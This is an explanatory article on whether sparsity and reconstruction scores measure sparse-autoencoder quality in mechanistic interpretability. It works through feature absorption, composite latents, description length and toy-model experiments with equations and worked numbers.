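# Do sparsity and reconstruction scores measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder?

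## What sparse autoencoders are trained to do and how they were scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can interpret. It reconstructs the numbers inside the larger model at one point in its processing as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each component will correspond to one concept, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. SAEs are among the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

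During 2023 and 2024, researchers compared SAE designs mostly by how few components an SAE used at a time and how accurately it rebuilt the activity. Neither measures whether the components match the concepts the model uses. In 2024 several researchers began to argue that an SAE's score could improve while its components got worse.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Studying the model by looking at what makes each neuron respond often fails, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One of these neurons responds to a mixture of academic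 citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells a researcher very little.

One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a concept that the model itself represents. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, which corresponds to a combination of neurons. In a space of 512 dimensions, at most 512 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so if a network represents thousands of features there, their directions must overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present at any token.

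That same condition gives researchers a way to recover the features. Working out thousands of unknowns from 512 numbers is normally impossible, but it can become possible if nearly all of the unknowns are zero. Solving the problem exactly takes too much computation, so Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE as an approximation that takes less. They also worried that a more powerful method might extract features that the model itself cannot access.

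### The equations

Write $x$ for an activation with $n$ numbers. An SAE of the kind that Bricken and colleagues used has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The vector $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, each giving the strength of one learned component, or latent. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it fires. The SAE's width, $M$, is usually much larger than $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons.

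Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the L1 norm, which adds up the strengths of all the latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE should give up for lower strengths. An SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents by shrinking every strength and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each direction at length one.

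The loss contains no labels and no information about what the model later does with the activation, so a latent is not guaranteed to match a feature. Many early papers used the word "feature" for both. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, called the learned components "latents" to keep the two apart. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents shows the difference. It clearly responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Yet it did not fire on several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different latent fired instead. Later work on feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, concerns gaps of this type.

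### L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of latents with a strength above zero per token, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE. L1 and L0 can rank sparsity in opposite orders. One latent firing at strength 10 gives an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 10, while twenty latents firing at strength 0.1 each give an L0 of 20 and an L1 of 2. The post *Faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals* calls L1 at best "a proxy for a proxy" of interpretability, because L1 is an unreliable measure of sparsity and sparsity is only a rough guide to interpretability.

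Reconstruction error is the mean squared error (MSE), $\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so many papers divide it by the error that results from always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{fraction of variance unexplained} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Variance explained is one minus this fraction.

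Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model's predictions. Researchers run the model three times on the same text: once normally, once with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations, and once with zeros in their place. Each time they record the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{zero} - CE_{SAE}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{normal}}$$

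Suppose the three losses are 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the SAE and 8.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is then $(8.0 - 3.2)/(8.0 - 3.0)$, or 96%. Some papers instead report the increase in loss from using the SAE, here 0.2, and call it delta loss. One reason is that zeros can damage the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss.

### Comparing two designs on the frontier

An SAE can buy accuracy with more active latents, so a single pair of numbers rarely settles which of two designs is better. Researchers train several SAEs of each design, vary $\lambda$, and plot error against L0. The curve of the best reconstruction at each level of L0 is the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. Here is a comparison with invented numbers, for two designs of the same width:

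| L0 | Variance unexplained, design A | Variance unexplained, design B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Design B has a lower error than A in every row, which researchers call a Pareto improvement. B also reaches an error of 0.16 with half as many active latents as A. If the only data were A at L0 50 and B at L0 20, neither would be a Pareto improvement over the other, since A would have the lower error and B the lower L0.

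Curves from trained SAEs have the same shape. Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates* lists results for SAEs with 131,072 latents on a one-layer model. As $\lambda$ rose from 2 to 5 to 10, L0 fell from about 100 to 39 to 20. Normalised error rose from 0.031 to 0.066 to 0.131, and loss recovered fell from 98.3% to 96.4% to 91.4%.

Such comparisons have to keep width fixed, or nearly so. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that a wider SAE reaches a low error more easily. Using these plots also assumes that L0 can be chosen freely, which *Sparse but Wrong* later disputed.

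### Why researchers relied on these scores

Researchers can't count how many of a language model's true features an SAE has recovered, because nobody has a list of those features. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, give this as the reason SAEs' success is hard to measure, and the audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) still starts from the same problem.

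A computer can calculate L0 and reconstruction error without such a list, using only the activations and the SAE, for any number of SAEs. Calculating loss recovered also requires running the language model. Human judgment is far slower. Bricken and colleagues' annotator scored examples from 162 latents and neurons, while their main SAE alone had 4,096 latents.

The scores also follow from the theory. If superposition is right, a correct decomposition should be sparse, and a decomposition that cannot rebuild the activation has left something out. There was also some early evidence that the scores tracked usefulness. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* describes tests on one narrow task, where a model must work out which of two named people a sentence refers to. Both sparsity and loss recovered correlated with how well researchers could steer the model by editing latents, and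 the correlation was stronger for sparsity. This suggests that the scores were not arbitrary, but one task is weak evidence that they rank autoencoders correctly in general.

### How the frontier became the headline result

In 2023, when the frontier was not yet the main result, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that could serve as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They tried the total information in the SAE and its data, but it did not generally correlate with interpretability or sparsity. They settled on a combination of manual inspection, the number of live latents and how often these fired, reconstruction loss, and toy models with known features. They trusted no metric more than human judgment. A blinded annotator, who was one of the authors, scored 412 ranges of activity, from weak firing to strong. The median score was 0 for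 neurons, meaning that the annotator could not form a hypothesis about them, and 12 for latents, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Bricken and colleagues also reported loss recovered, 79% for the main SAE and 94.5% for the widest, but asked readers to treat these numbers with great caution.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, April 2024) set out to fix shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty that makes active latents too weak. If a latent should have strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$, training minimises $(1 - f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the strength the latent is given. The minimum is at $f = 1/2$, half the proper strength. A Gated SAE uses one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their strengths, and applies the penalty only to the selection. The paper's main finding was a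 Pareto improvement in L0 and loss recovered on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for comparable fidelity, even though the standard SAEs had 50% more latents to make up for the extra compute used to train Gated SAEs.

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, followed in June with the TopK SAE. It keeps the $k$ strongest latents and zeroes the rest, which sets L0 directly and removes the need for a penalty. It had a better frontier than the standard ReLU design and a comparable one to Gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues state that the end goal is to find features useful for applications, not to improve the frontier. They also ran other tests, including whether single latents could predict the labels in 61 datasets.

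*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., July 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE. Each latent fires only above a learned threshold, and the loss penalises L0 directly. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs and consistently better than Gated SAEs at a given sparsity.

Both Google DeepMind papers report blinded human ratings alongside their frontier plots. For Gated SAEs, raters judged 342 latents, and the difference from the standard design was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the paper concludes only that the two are at least comparable. For JumpReLU, five raters judged 405 latents and found the three designs similarly interpretable. These ratings make a large loss of interpretability unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about small differences, since the JumpReLU study covered only five latents from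 each of 81 SAEs. Raters also worked from text on which a latent fired, which gave them little help in spotting text on which it should have fired but did not.

Researchers used the frontier without agreeing that it measured quality. When Lieberum and colleagues released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 SAEs, in August 2024, they put the frontier first among their evaluations but wrote that there was "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for an SAE or its latents. In *SAEBench*, a later suite of eight tests, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) write that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction has dominated SAE development, and they call it necessary but not sufficient.

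### Training loss, evaluation score and Goodhart's law

The standard SAE is trained to minimize squared error plus an L1 penalty, but researchers judge it by L0, the number of active latents, together with reconstruction error or loss recovered. Training uses L1 because L0 is a count and provides no gradient to follow. TopK and JumpReLU narrowed this gap between the loss and the scores by controlling L0 directly during training. Critics object to both the loss, because its flaws distort the latents themselves, and the scores, because their flaws lead researchers to pick the wrong design.

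Anthropic's August *Circuits Updates* (2024) raises the concern that the new designs might have a better L0 only because they optimise it more directly. The team tested the designs with measures of how well a language model could predict when latents fire, and judged them better than standard SAEs. However, the team already believed that a lower loss means better latents, and for that reason had chosen these measures partly because they agreed with the loss on standard SAEs. The tests are therefore not fully independent evidence for that belief.

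The general worry is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If this applies to SAEs, a low L0 and a low error are useful signs of quality only until people train and design SAEs to achieve them. After that, an SAE may improve its score in ways unrelated to capturing features.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February describes replacing the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off for strongly active latents and so avoids shrinking them. The new SAEs were a Pareto improvement in L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many fired far too often, some on more than 10% of tokens. By August the problem had gone, probably because of other changes to training, so the tanh penalty does not always produce bad latents. But in February the researchers had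 found the problem only by looking at the latents, as it was not visible in the L0 and loss-recovered figures.

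## Mathematical arguments that a better score can come from worse latents

Several short arguments give reason to think the tanh SAE results had a more general cause than one training recipe. The arguments are about cases simple enough to work out by hand, with the true features specified in advance. In these cases, an SAE with the wrong latents can score better than one with the right latents.

### A perfect score without any structure

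In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent per token and has decoder directions that densely fill the activation space. Every activation lies along some latent's direction, so the SAE reconstructs it perfectly with an L0 of 1, which is the best possible position on the frontier. But each latent represents only a tiny region of the space, so studying the latents would reveal nothing about how the activations are put together.

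No real SAE comes near this limit. If activations of 512 numbers pointed in all directions equally often, an SAE with one active latent would need more than $10^{250}$ latents to keep the unexplained variance at 10%. So the limit proves that a perfect score does not guarantee good latents, but it does not show whether SAEs of ordinary width have this problem.

The same reasoning explains why frontier comparisons have to keep width fixed. Picking one latent out of 1,024 conveys 10 bits, and picking one out of about a million conveys 20, so at the same L0 the wider SAE passes more information to its decoder. The arguments that follow apply even when width is fixed.

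### Common combinations and rare features

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued that a sparsity penalty favours latents for common combinations of features. Suppose a model has three features at some layer. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each feature. It could instead learn one for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone, and a composite latent for both together. Then only one latent fires, rather than two, whenever features 1 and 2 occur together. But the SAE has no latent left for feature 3, so a researcher studying it would never find out that feature 3 exists.

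A ReLU encoder can do this with weights (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1) for the three latents and an offset of −1 on the composite, where each activation is written as the strengths of features 1 and 2. The input (1, 0) then activates only the first latent, (0, 1) only the second, and (1, 1) only the composite.

Till made the argument in words, but a small calculation shows when it holds. Let the features be perpendicular directions of length one, and let each active latent add $\lambda$ to the loss, as in a JumpReLU SAE. Each time features 1 and 2 coincide, the composite saves $\lambda$. Each time feature 3 occurs, the SAE with the composite misses it, which adds 1 to the squared error but saves the $\lambda$ that a latent for it would have cost. If $p_{12}$ is the probability that features 1 and 2 coincide and $p_3$ the probability of feature 3, the composite gives the lower loss when

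$$\lambda\,p_{12} > (1-\lambda)\,p_3$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, features 1 and 2 must occur together more than nine times as often as feature 3 occurs. The composite reduces the penalty by less under L1, because two latents of strength 1 have a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a composite with a unit-length decoder direction needs strength $\sqrt{2}$ and has a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

Lowering $\lambda$ far enough would give feature 3 its own latent, but Till replied that this also weakens the pressure towards sparse latents, and doubted that any value of $\lambda$ avoids both problems. Adding a fourth latent works if features 1 and 2 always occur in the same proportion. Otherwise, the SAE may use the new latent for another mixture of features 1 and 2, leaving feature 3 without one.

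Till used this to reinterpret feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace one latent in a narrow SAE. Bricken and colleagues had found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and a wider SAE had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the model's true features might be even more specific, and that narrow SAEs summarize them coarsely. On Till's account, the model has a feature for "the" and others for topics, and a wider SAE has room for more of their combinations. Both accounts predict that wider SAEs will have more specific latents, so observing feature splitting doesn't show which is right.

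As a remedy, Till proposed penalizing similar decoder directions, since combinations that share a feature overlap. A commenter tried a version of this penalty on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 and L0 rose from about 17 to about 18, so the new SAE was slightly worse on both reconstruction and sparsity. The commenter did not report whether its latents were better.

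*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that a composite latent, which represents several concepts together, can give lower reconstruction error even without a sparsity penalty. In the paper's toy model, the SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts and a fixed limit on how many latents can be active at once. Suppose there are three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and two latents, both of which may be active. If one latent represents $k$, the other can represent $j$ alone or $i$ and $j$ together. The composite gives lower error exactly when $i$ and $j$ occur together more often than $j$ occurs without $i$.

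Suppose $i$ and $j$ occur together in 10% of activations, $k$ occurs alone in 10%, and $i$ and $j$ each occur alone in 2%. An SAE with two latents that each represent one concept must leave out one of the three concepts. Leaving out $k$ gives the lowest average squared error, 0.10. An SAE with a composite latent for $i$ and $j$ and a second latent for $k$ has an error of only 0.04, because its reconstruction is wrong only when $i$ or $j$ occurs alone.

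Mencattini and colleagues also prove that requiring latents to represent single concepts can never improve the best available combination of L0 and error, and may worsen it. This holds for any data, because adding a requirement to a search cannot improve the best result. How much the combination worsens depends on the data. They calculated this for perpendicular concepts that are either fully present or absent, and they present the result as a principle rather than a prediction for real SAEs. They describe composites as the optimal response to concepts that occur together, so better training alone would not remove them.

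### Colours and shapes

The problem can occur without rare features or tight budgets. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates it with colours and shapes, before decomposing trained latents to look for composites. In the example, a network represents red, green or blue objects that are circles, squares or triangles. Each activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction, so nine activations are possible.

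An SAE with six latents, one per colour and one per shape, reconstructs all nine colour-shape pairs perfectly. Two latents fire for each pair, so its L0 is 2. An SAE with nine latents, one for each pair such as "blue square", also reconstructs them perfectly, with an L0 of 1. If the six colour and shape directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the L1 penalty also falls, from 2 to about 1.41. The nine-latent SAE is better by every score in the previous section.

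The result is the same if the width is fixed at nine. The three spare latents don't help the SAE with separate colours and shapes, whose L0 stays at 2. The colours and shapes only need to occur at the same token, and can otherwise be statistically independent, so that knowing an object's colour doesn't help predict its shape.

The composites have drawbacks that these scores don't measure. To find out whether an object is blue, a researcher has to check three latents instead of one. If blue triangles never appeared in training, the SAE with six latents can still represent one, but the other SAE has no latent for it. If only one composite may fire, the closest one leaves 75% of the activation's squared length unexplained. Tests on more of the same data would not reveal this, because that data would have no blue triangles either.

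A defender of the SAE can object that composites are the natural units of such data, since no colour ever appears without a shape. The nine activations also do not determine the colour directions, because adding any vector $v$ to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every sum unchanged. Calling the composites an error therefore assumes a decomposition that the activations alone cannot identify.

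The objection is sound for this data set, but it is weaker if colours and shapes sometimes appear alone. Suppose a quarter of activations contain only a colour or only a shape. The SAE with six latents then has an L0 of 1.75, while an SAE with 15 latents, one for each of the nine pairs and six single features, still has an L0 of 1. Composites therefore have a lower L0 even when the data give good reason to treat the features as separate. The language model's later layers can also provide evidence. If they respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, then the model uses blue as a feature, but neither L0 nor reconstruction error takes that into account.

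Another objection is that the strengths of colour and shape can vary, while a composite latent has one direction and so fixes their ratio. If the colour has strength $a$ and the shape has strength $b$, a "blue square" latent minimises the squared error by giving both the strength $(a+b)/2$, which leaves an error of $(a-b)^2/2$. If $a$ and $b$ vary independently around the same mean with variance $\sigma^2$, the average error is $\sigma^2$. Two separate latents leave no error but add another $\lambda$ to the loss.

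With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, composites therefore score better than separate latents only when $\lambda > \sigma^2$. This threshold is $1/12$, or about 0.083, if strengths are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and 0.01 if they have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At low penalties, variation in strength favors separate latents. The effect is weaker in wide SAEs, which have room for several composites of the same pair at different ratios, as Till had pointed out.

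### The proof that absorption lowers the loss

In the cases so far, composites replace separate latents. Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains and appears to work, even though a more specific latent fires in its place on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) proves that an SAE can lower its loss through absorption when one feature implies another.

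Let $f_1$ be the feature "starts with S" and $f_2$ the feature for the word "short". They are perpendicular directions of length one, and each has strength 1 when present. Since "short" starts with S, $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Three activations are possible: $f_1 + f_2$ with probability $p_{11}$, $f_1$ alone with probability $p_{10}$, and neither. The SAE has two latents and no offsets. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

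$$\text{encoder: } e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2,\quad e_2 = f_2 \qquad\qquad \text{decoder: } d_1 = f_1,\quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At $\delta = 0$ each latent represents one feature. At $\delta = 1$ the "short" latent adds the whole "starts with S" direction, and the encoder of the "starts with S" latent fully subtracts "short".

The proof goes through the possible activations. When the input is $f_1$ alone, the strengths are $z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_1 \cdot f_1) = 1$ and $z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_2 \cdot f_1) = 0$, so the reconstruction is $d_1 = f_1$, which is correct. When the input is $f_1 + f_2$, the strengths are $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

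$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The "short" latent adds back exactly what the "starts with S" latent no longer contributes. When neither feature is present, both strengths and the reconstruction are zero. The error is therefore zero for every $\delta$.

The sparsity penalty does depend on $\delta$. The strengths add up to $(1-\delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$ on "short" and to 1 on other words starting with S. Their average is

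$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

and it falls at the rate $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises. So any increase in absorption lowers the total loss, as long as "short" ever occurs. With $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, the average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof leaves the lengths of decoder directions free. The direction $d_2$ has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which grows from 1 to about 1.41, so part of the saving comes from the longer direction. With all lengths fixed at one, as in Bricken and colleagues' SAEs, the "short" latent needs strength $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the average becomes

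$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

This also keeps falling from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, though only to about 0.27. The free lengths exaggerate the gain, but the conclusion holds without them.

| Degree of absorption, $\delta$ | Strength of the "starts with S" latent on "short" | Average penalty, free lengths | Average penalty, unit lengths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
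| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

An L1 penalty falls with each small step towards absorption, but an L0 penalty falls only when absorption is complete, because until then both latents fire on "short", however weakly. Full absorption lowers the SAE's L0 by one sixth with no loss of accuracy, which is a Pareto improvement on a frontier plot.

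The proof compares only SAEs of this form, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It does not establish that full absorption is the best of all solutions or that training will arrive at it. They did find absorption in toy models and in every language-model SAE they tested. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives another construction, which scales down the encoder of a latent that covers several sub-concepts until the latent no longer fires on the sub-concept that activates it most weakly, then adds a new latent for that sub-concept. This may help explain why the exceptions look arbitrary to a person, since they depend on how strongly each sub-concept activates the latent, which need not match any distinction in meaning.

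The result also depends on "short" never occurring without "starts with S". Suppose the specific feature occurs alone with probability $p_{01}$. When it does, the specific latent still adds a share $\delta$ of the general feature, which causes a squared error of $\delta^2$. With free lengths, the loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda p_{11}/(2p_{01})$, or at 1 if that is smaller. If the general feature is present 95% of the time that the specific one is, and $\lambda = 0.05$, the best $\delta$ is about 0.48, so the imperfect hierarchy reduces absorption but doesn't prevent it.

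The effect of absorption also depends on how strongly each feature is active. Suppose "starts with S" has strength $a$, "short" has strength $b$, and absorption is full. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the general latent fires with strength $a - b$ to make up the difference. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, meaning that the general latent fires but too weakly. The reconstruction stays perfect and the L1 penalty is still lower than without absorption, but two latents are active again, so the gain in L0 disappears. If $a$ is smaller than $b$, the SAE adds too much of "starts with S", which gives a squared error of $(b-a)^2$.

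In one sense, absorption is legitimate compression. Anyone who sees the "short" latent fire and knows English can infer that the word starts with S, so a second latent adds no information. But someone who uses the "starts with S" latent as a detector will miss "short", and cannot tell from the latent's name or strongest examples that it has exceptions. Missing the word "short" is harmless, but it would be harmful if a latent for deceptive behaviour had similar exceptions.

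Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for a different case, as they point out, in which compression does lose information. Several related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active at once. Each consists of a shared "fruit" direction plus its own direction of length $\alpha$. Firing one latent for each of the $k$ fruits costs $\lambda k$ and leaves no error. Firing only a "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

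$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three fruits and $\alpha^2 = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.15. Above it, the SAE with the lowest loss does not distinguish between the fruits. This loss of information raises the reconstruction error, whereas the absorption in Chanin and colleagues' proof leaves the error at zero.

### Scoring SAEs by description length

If some composites are good compression and others are not, one option is to measure compression directly. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to rank SAEs by description length, the number of bits needed to send the activations to someone else at a chosen accuracy. The sender transmits the strengths of the latents for each activation, and the decoder once. Among SAEs with the same error, the one with the shortest description is best. For an SAE of width $M$ that spends $B$ bits on each strength,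 the cost per activation is at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 M)$$

The term $\log_2 M$ is the number of bits needed to specify which latent fired. It grows without limit as the SAE widens, so the infinitely wide SAE in Gao and colleagues' footnote gets the worst possible score instead of the best.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. A typical SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original numbers takes 5,376 bits. For an SAE with a separate latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket. The formula adds them, which gives about 2,006 bits. The typical SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin, and it is the only one of the three that loses information, since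 it explains 93% of the variance.

They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the data set, and the densest had latents that looked like small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description had latents resembling pen strokes, which many digits share. This result fits the proposal, but it rests on visual inspection of latents from one simple set of images.

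Description length can also count against composites. Take two features that are each present 20% of the time. An SAE can represent them with two latents, or with three that never fire together: one for each feature alone and one for both. The three latents always have the lower L0. But if the features are independent, the three latents take 1.51 bits per activation, compared with 1.44 for the two. If both features are present 15% of the time, the three latents take only 1.18 bits, while the two still take 1.44. So adding the composite latent shortens the description only when its two features occur together often enough.

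These figures come from coding each latent independently. A latent that fires with probability $p$ then costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per activation, leaving aside the cost of its strength. In the colour-shape case, each of the six latents fires a third of the time, for a total of $6 \times 0.918 = 5.51$ bits. Each of the nine composites fires a ninth of the time, for a total of $9 \times 0.503 = 4.53$ bits. The composites win again. The same calculation favours absorption:

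| Case | SAE | L0 | Bits, latents coded independently | Bits, latents coded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 separate latents | 2 | 5.51 | 3.17 |
| Colours and shapes | 9 composites | 1 | 4.53 | 3.17 |
| "Starts with S" and "short" | No absorption | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| "Starts with S" and "short" | Full absorption | 0.25 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

The last column gives the description length under the best possible code, which exploits every regularity in how latents fire together, such as the fact that exactly one colour is always present. The two SAEs in each pair have equal lengths under that code because their latents carry the same information. One scores better than the other in the previous column only because the code used there ignores these regularities. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore them because people need to be able to understand each latent without checking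 thousands of others.

They make an exception for hierarchies such as "animal" and "bird", where the sender mentions "bird" only if "animal" is active. For "starts with S" and "short", this code takes 0.99 bits, compared with 1.01 for full absorption, so an SAE built around such hierarchies would score slightly better by keeping the general latent whole. Picking one colour and one shape would likewise shorten the code for the six latents to 3.17 bits. But the designer has to know the hierarchy or groups in advance, or find a way to learn them.

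*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare SAEs whose latents come in blocks with ordinary SAEs on DINOv3, a vision model. At the chosen level of error, the block SAEs needed fewer bits at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four dimensions needed the fewest. This is evidence that the activations have structure that single directions describe inefficiently, but it does not show that the blocks correspond to concepts the model uses.

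The remaining way to penalise composites is to count the bits needed to send the dictionary, meaning the set of decoder directions. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition but then set it aside, because the sender transmits it only once. In the colour-shape case the nine composites need three extra directions, which take 18,432 bits if each has 768 numbers of 8 bits. The composites save 0.98 bits per activation, so the savings exceed the extra bits after about 19,000 activations. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on far more data than that, 40 billion tokens.

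Composite latents can still require fewer bits in total when they combine many attributes. Ten attributes of three values each can be represented by 30 separate latents or 59,049 composites. Specifying the extra directions takes about 363 million bits, but the composites save about 10 bits per activation, so they require fewer bits overall after about 35 million activations.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes such a per-direction penalty in the training loss. In addition to the error and an L1 penalty, the loss includes each direction's largest activation anywhere in the data set. An unused direction therefore adds nothing, and how often a direction fires doesn't affect the amount it adds. Again, the per-direction penalty stays fixed while the L1 reduction from composites grows with every activation. To keep the composites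 out, a researcher would have to increase the per-direction penalty in proportion to the size of the data set. Description length doesn't justify that increase, because the decoder is sent only once.

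## Experiments on artificial data where the true features are known

The calculations so far compare SAEs with hand-chosen latents, so they prove that wrong latents can score better, but not that training will find them. To test that, researchers choose a set of features, generate activations from them, train an SAE on those activations and check its latents against the features. Early tests of Till's argument and of absorption used four features, and the main benchmark of this kind now has 16,384.

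### Pairs of features in a two-dimensional model

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used data with two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes. Every input contains one feature from each set, and all four pairs are equally common. A small network is trained to compress the four features into two dimensions and then recover them. It stores the two members of each set as opposite directions, so the four features form a cross. The team trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the two-dimensional activations, over a grid of learning rates and sparsity coefficients.

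At first, both features in an input always had the same strength. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs, which lie halfway between the arms of the cross. At the main setting, only one of five SAEs found even one true feature, and no region of the grid reliably avoided the problem. The team concedes that pairs are arguably the natural units of such data, so we can conclude little from this result alone.

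The more informative test varied the two strengths independently. The SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly than before, although the previous section gave a reason to expect separate latents, which is that one composite latent fixes the ratio between its features. This is probably because, in two dimensions, a second composite latent can correct the ratio. Suppose a colour (1, 0) has strength $a$ and a shape (0, 1) has strength $b$, with $a > b$. The latent for this pair can fire at $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent for the same colour with the opposite shape at $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Together they reconstruct the activation exactly. Their L1 penalty is proportional to $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$, compared with $a+b$ for the true features. If strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, these average 0.94 and 1. An SAE with composite latents and one with the true features therefore both have perfect reconstruction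 and an L0 of 2, but the training loss is slightly lower for the composite latents.

Anders and colleagues then made 75% of inputs contain only one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but others still learned pairs, with no clear dependence on the training settings. If the network still stores the features as a cross, the same calculation gives an average penalty of 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the pairs. The loss is then lower for the true features, so the SAEs that still learned pairs probably got stuck during optimisation, and a better score would correctly identify the better SAE.

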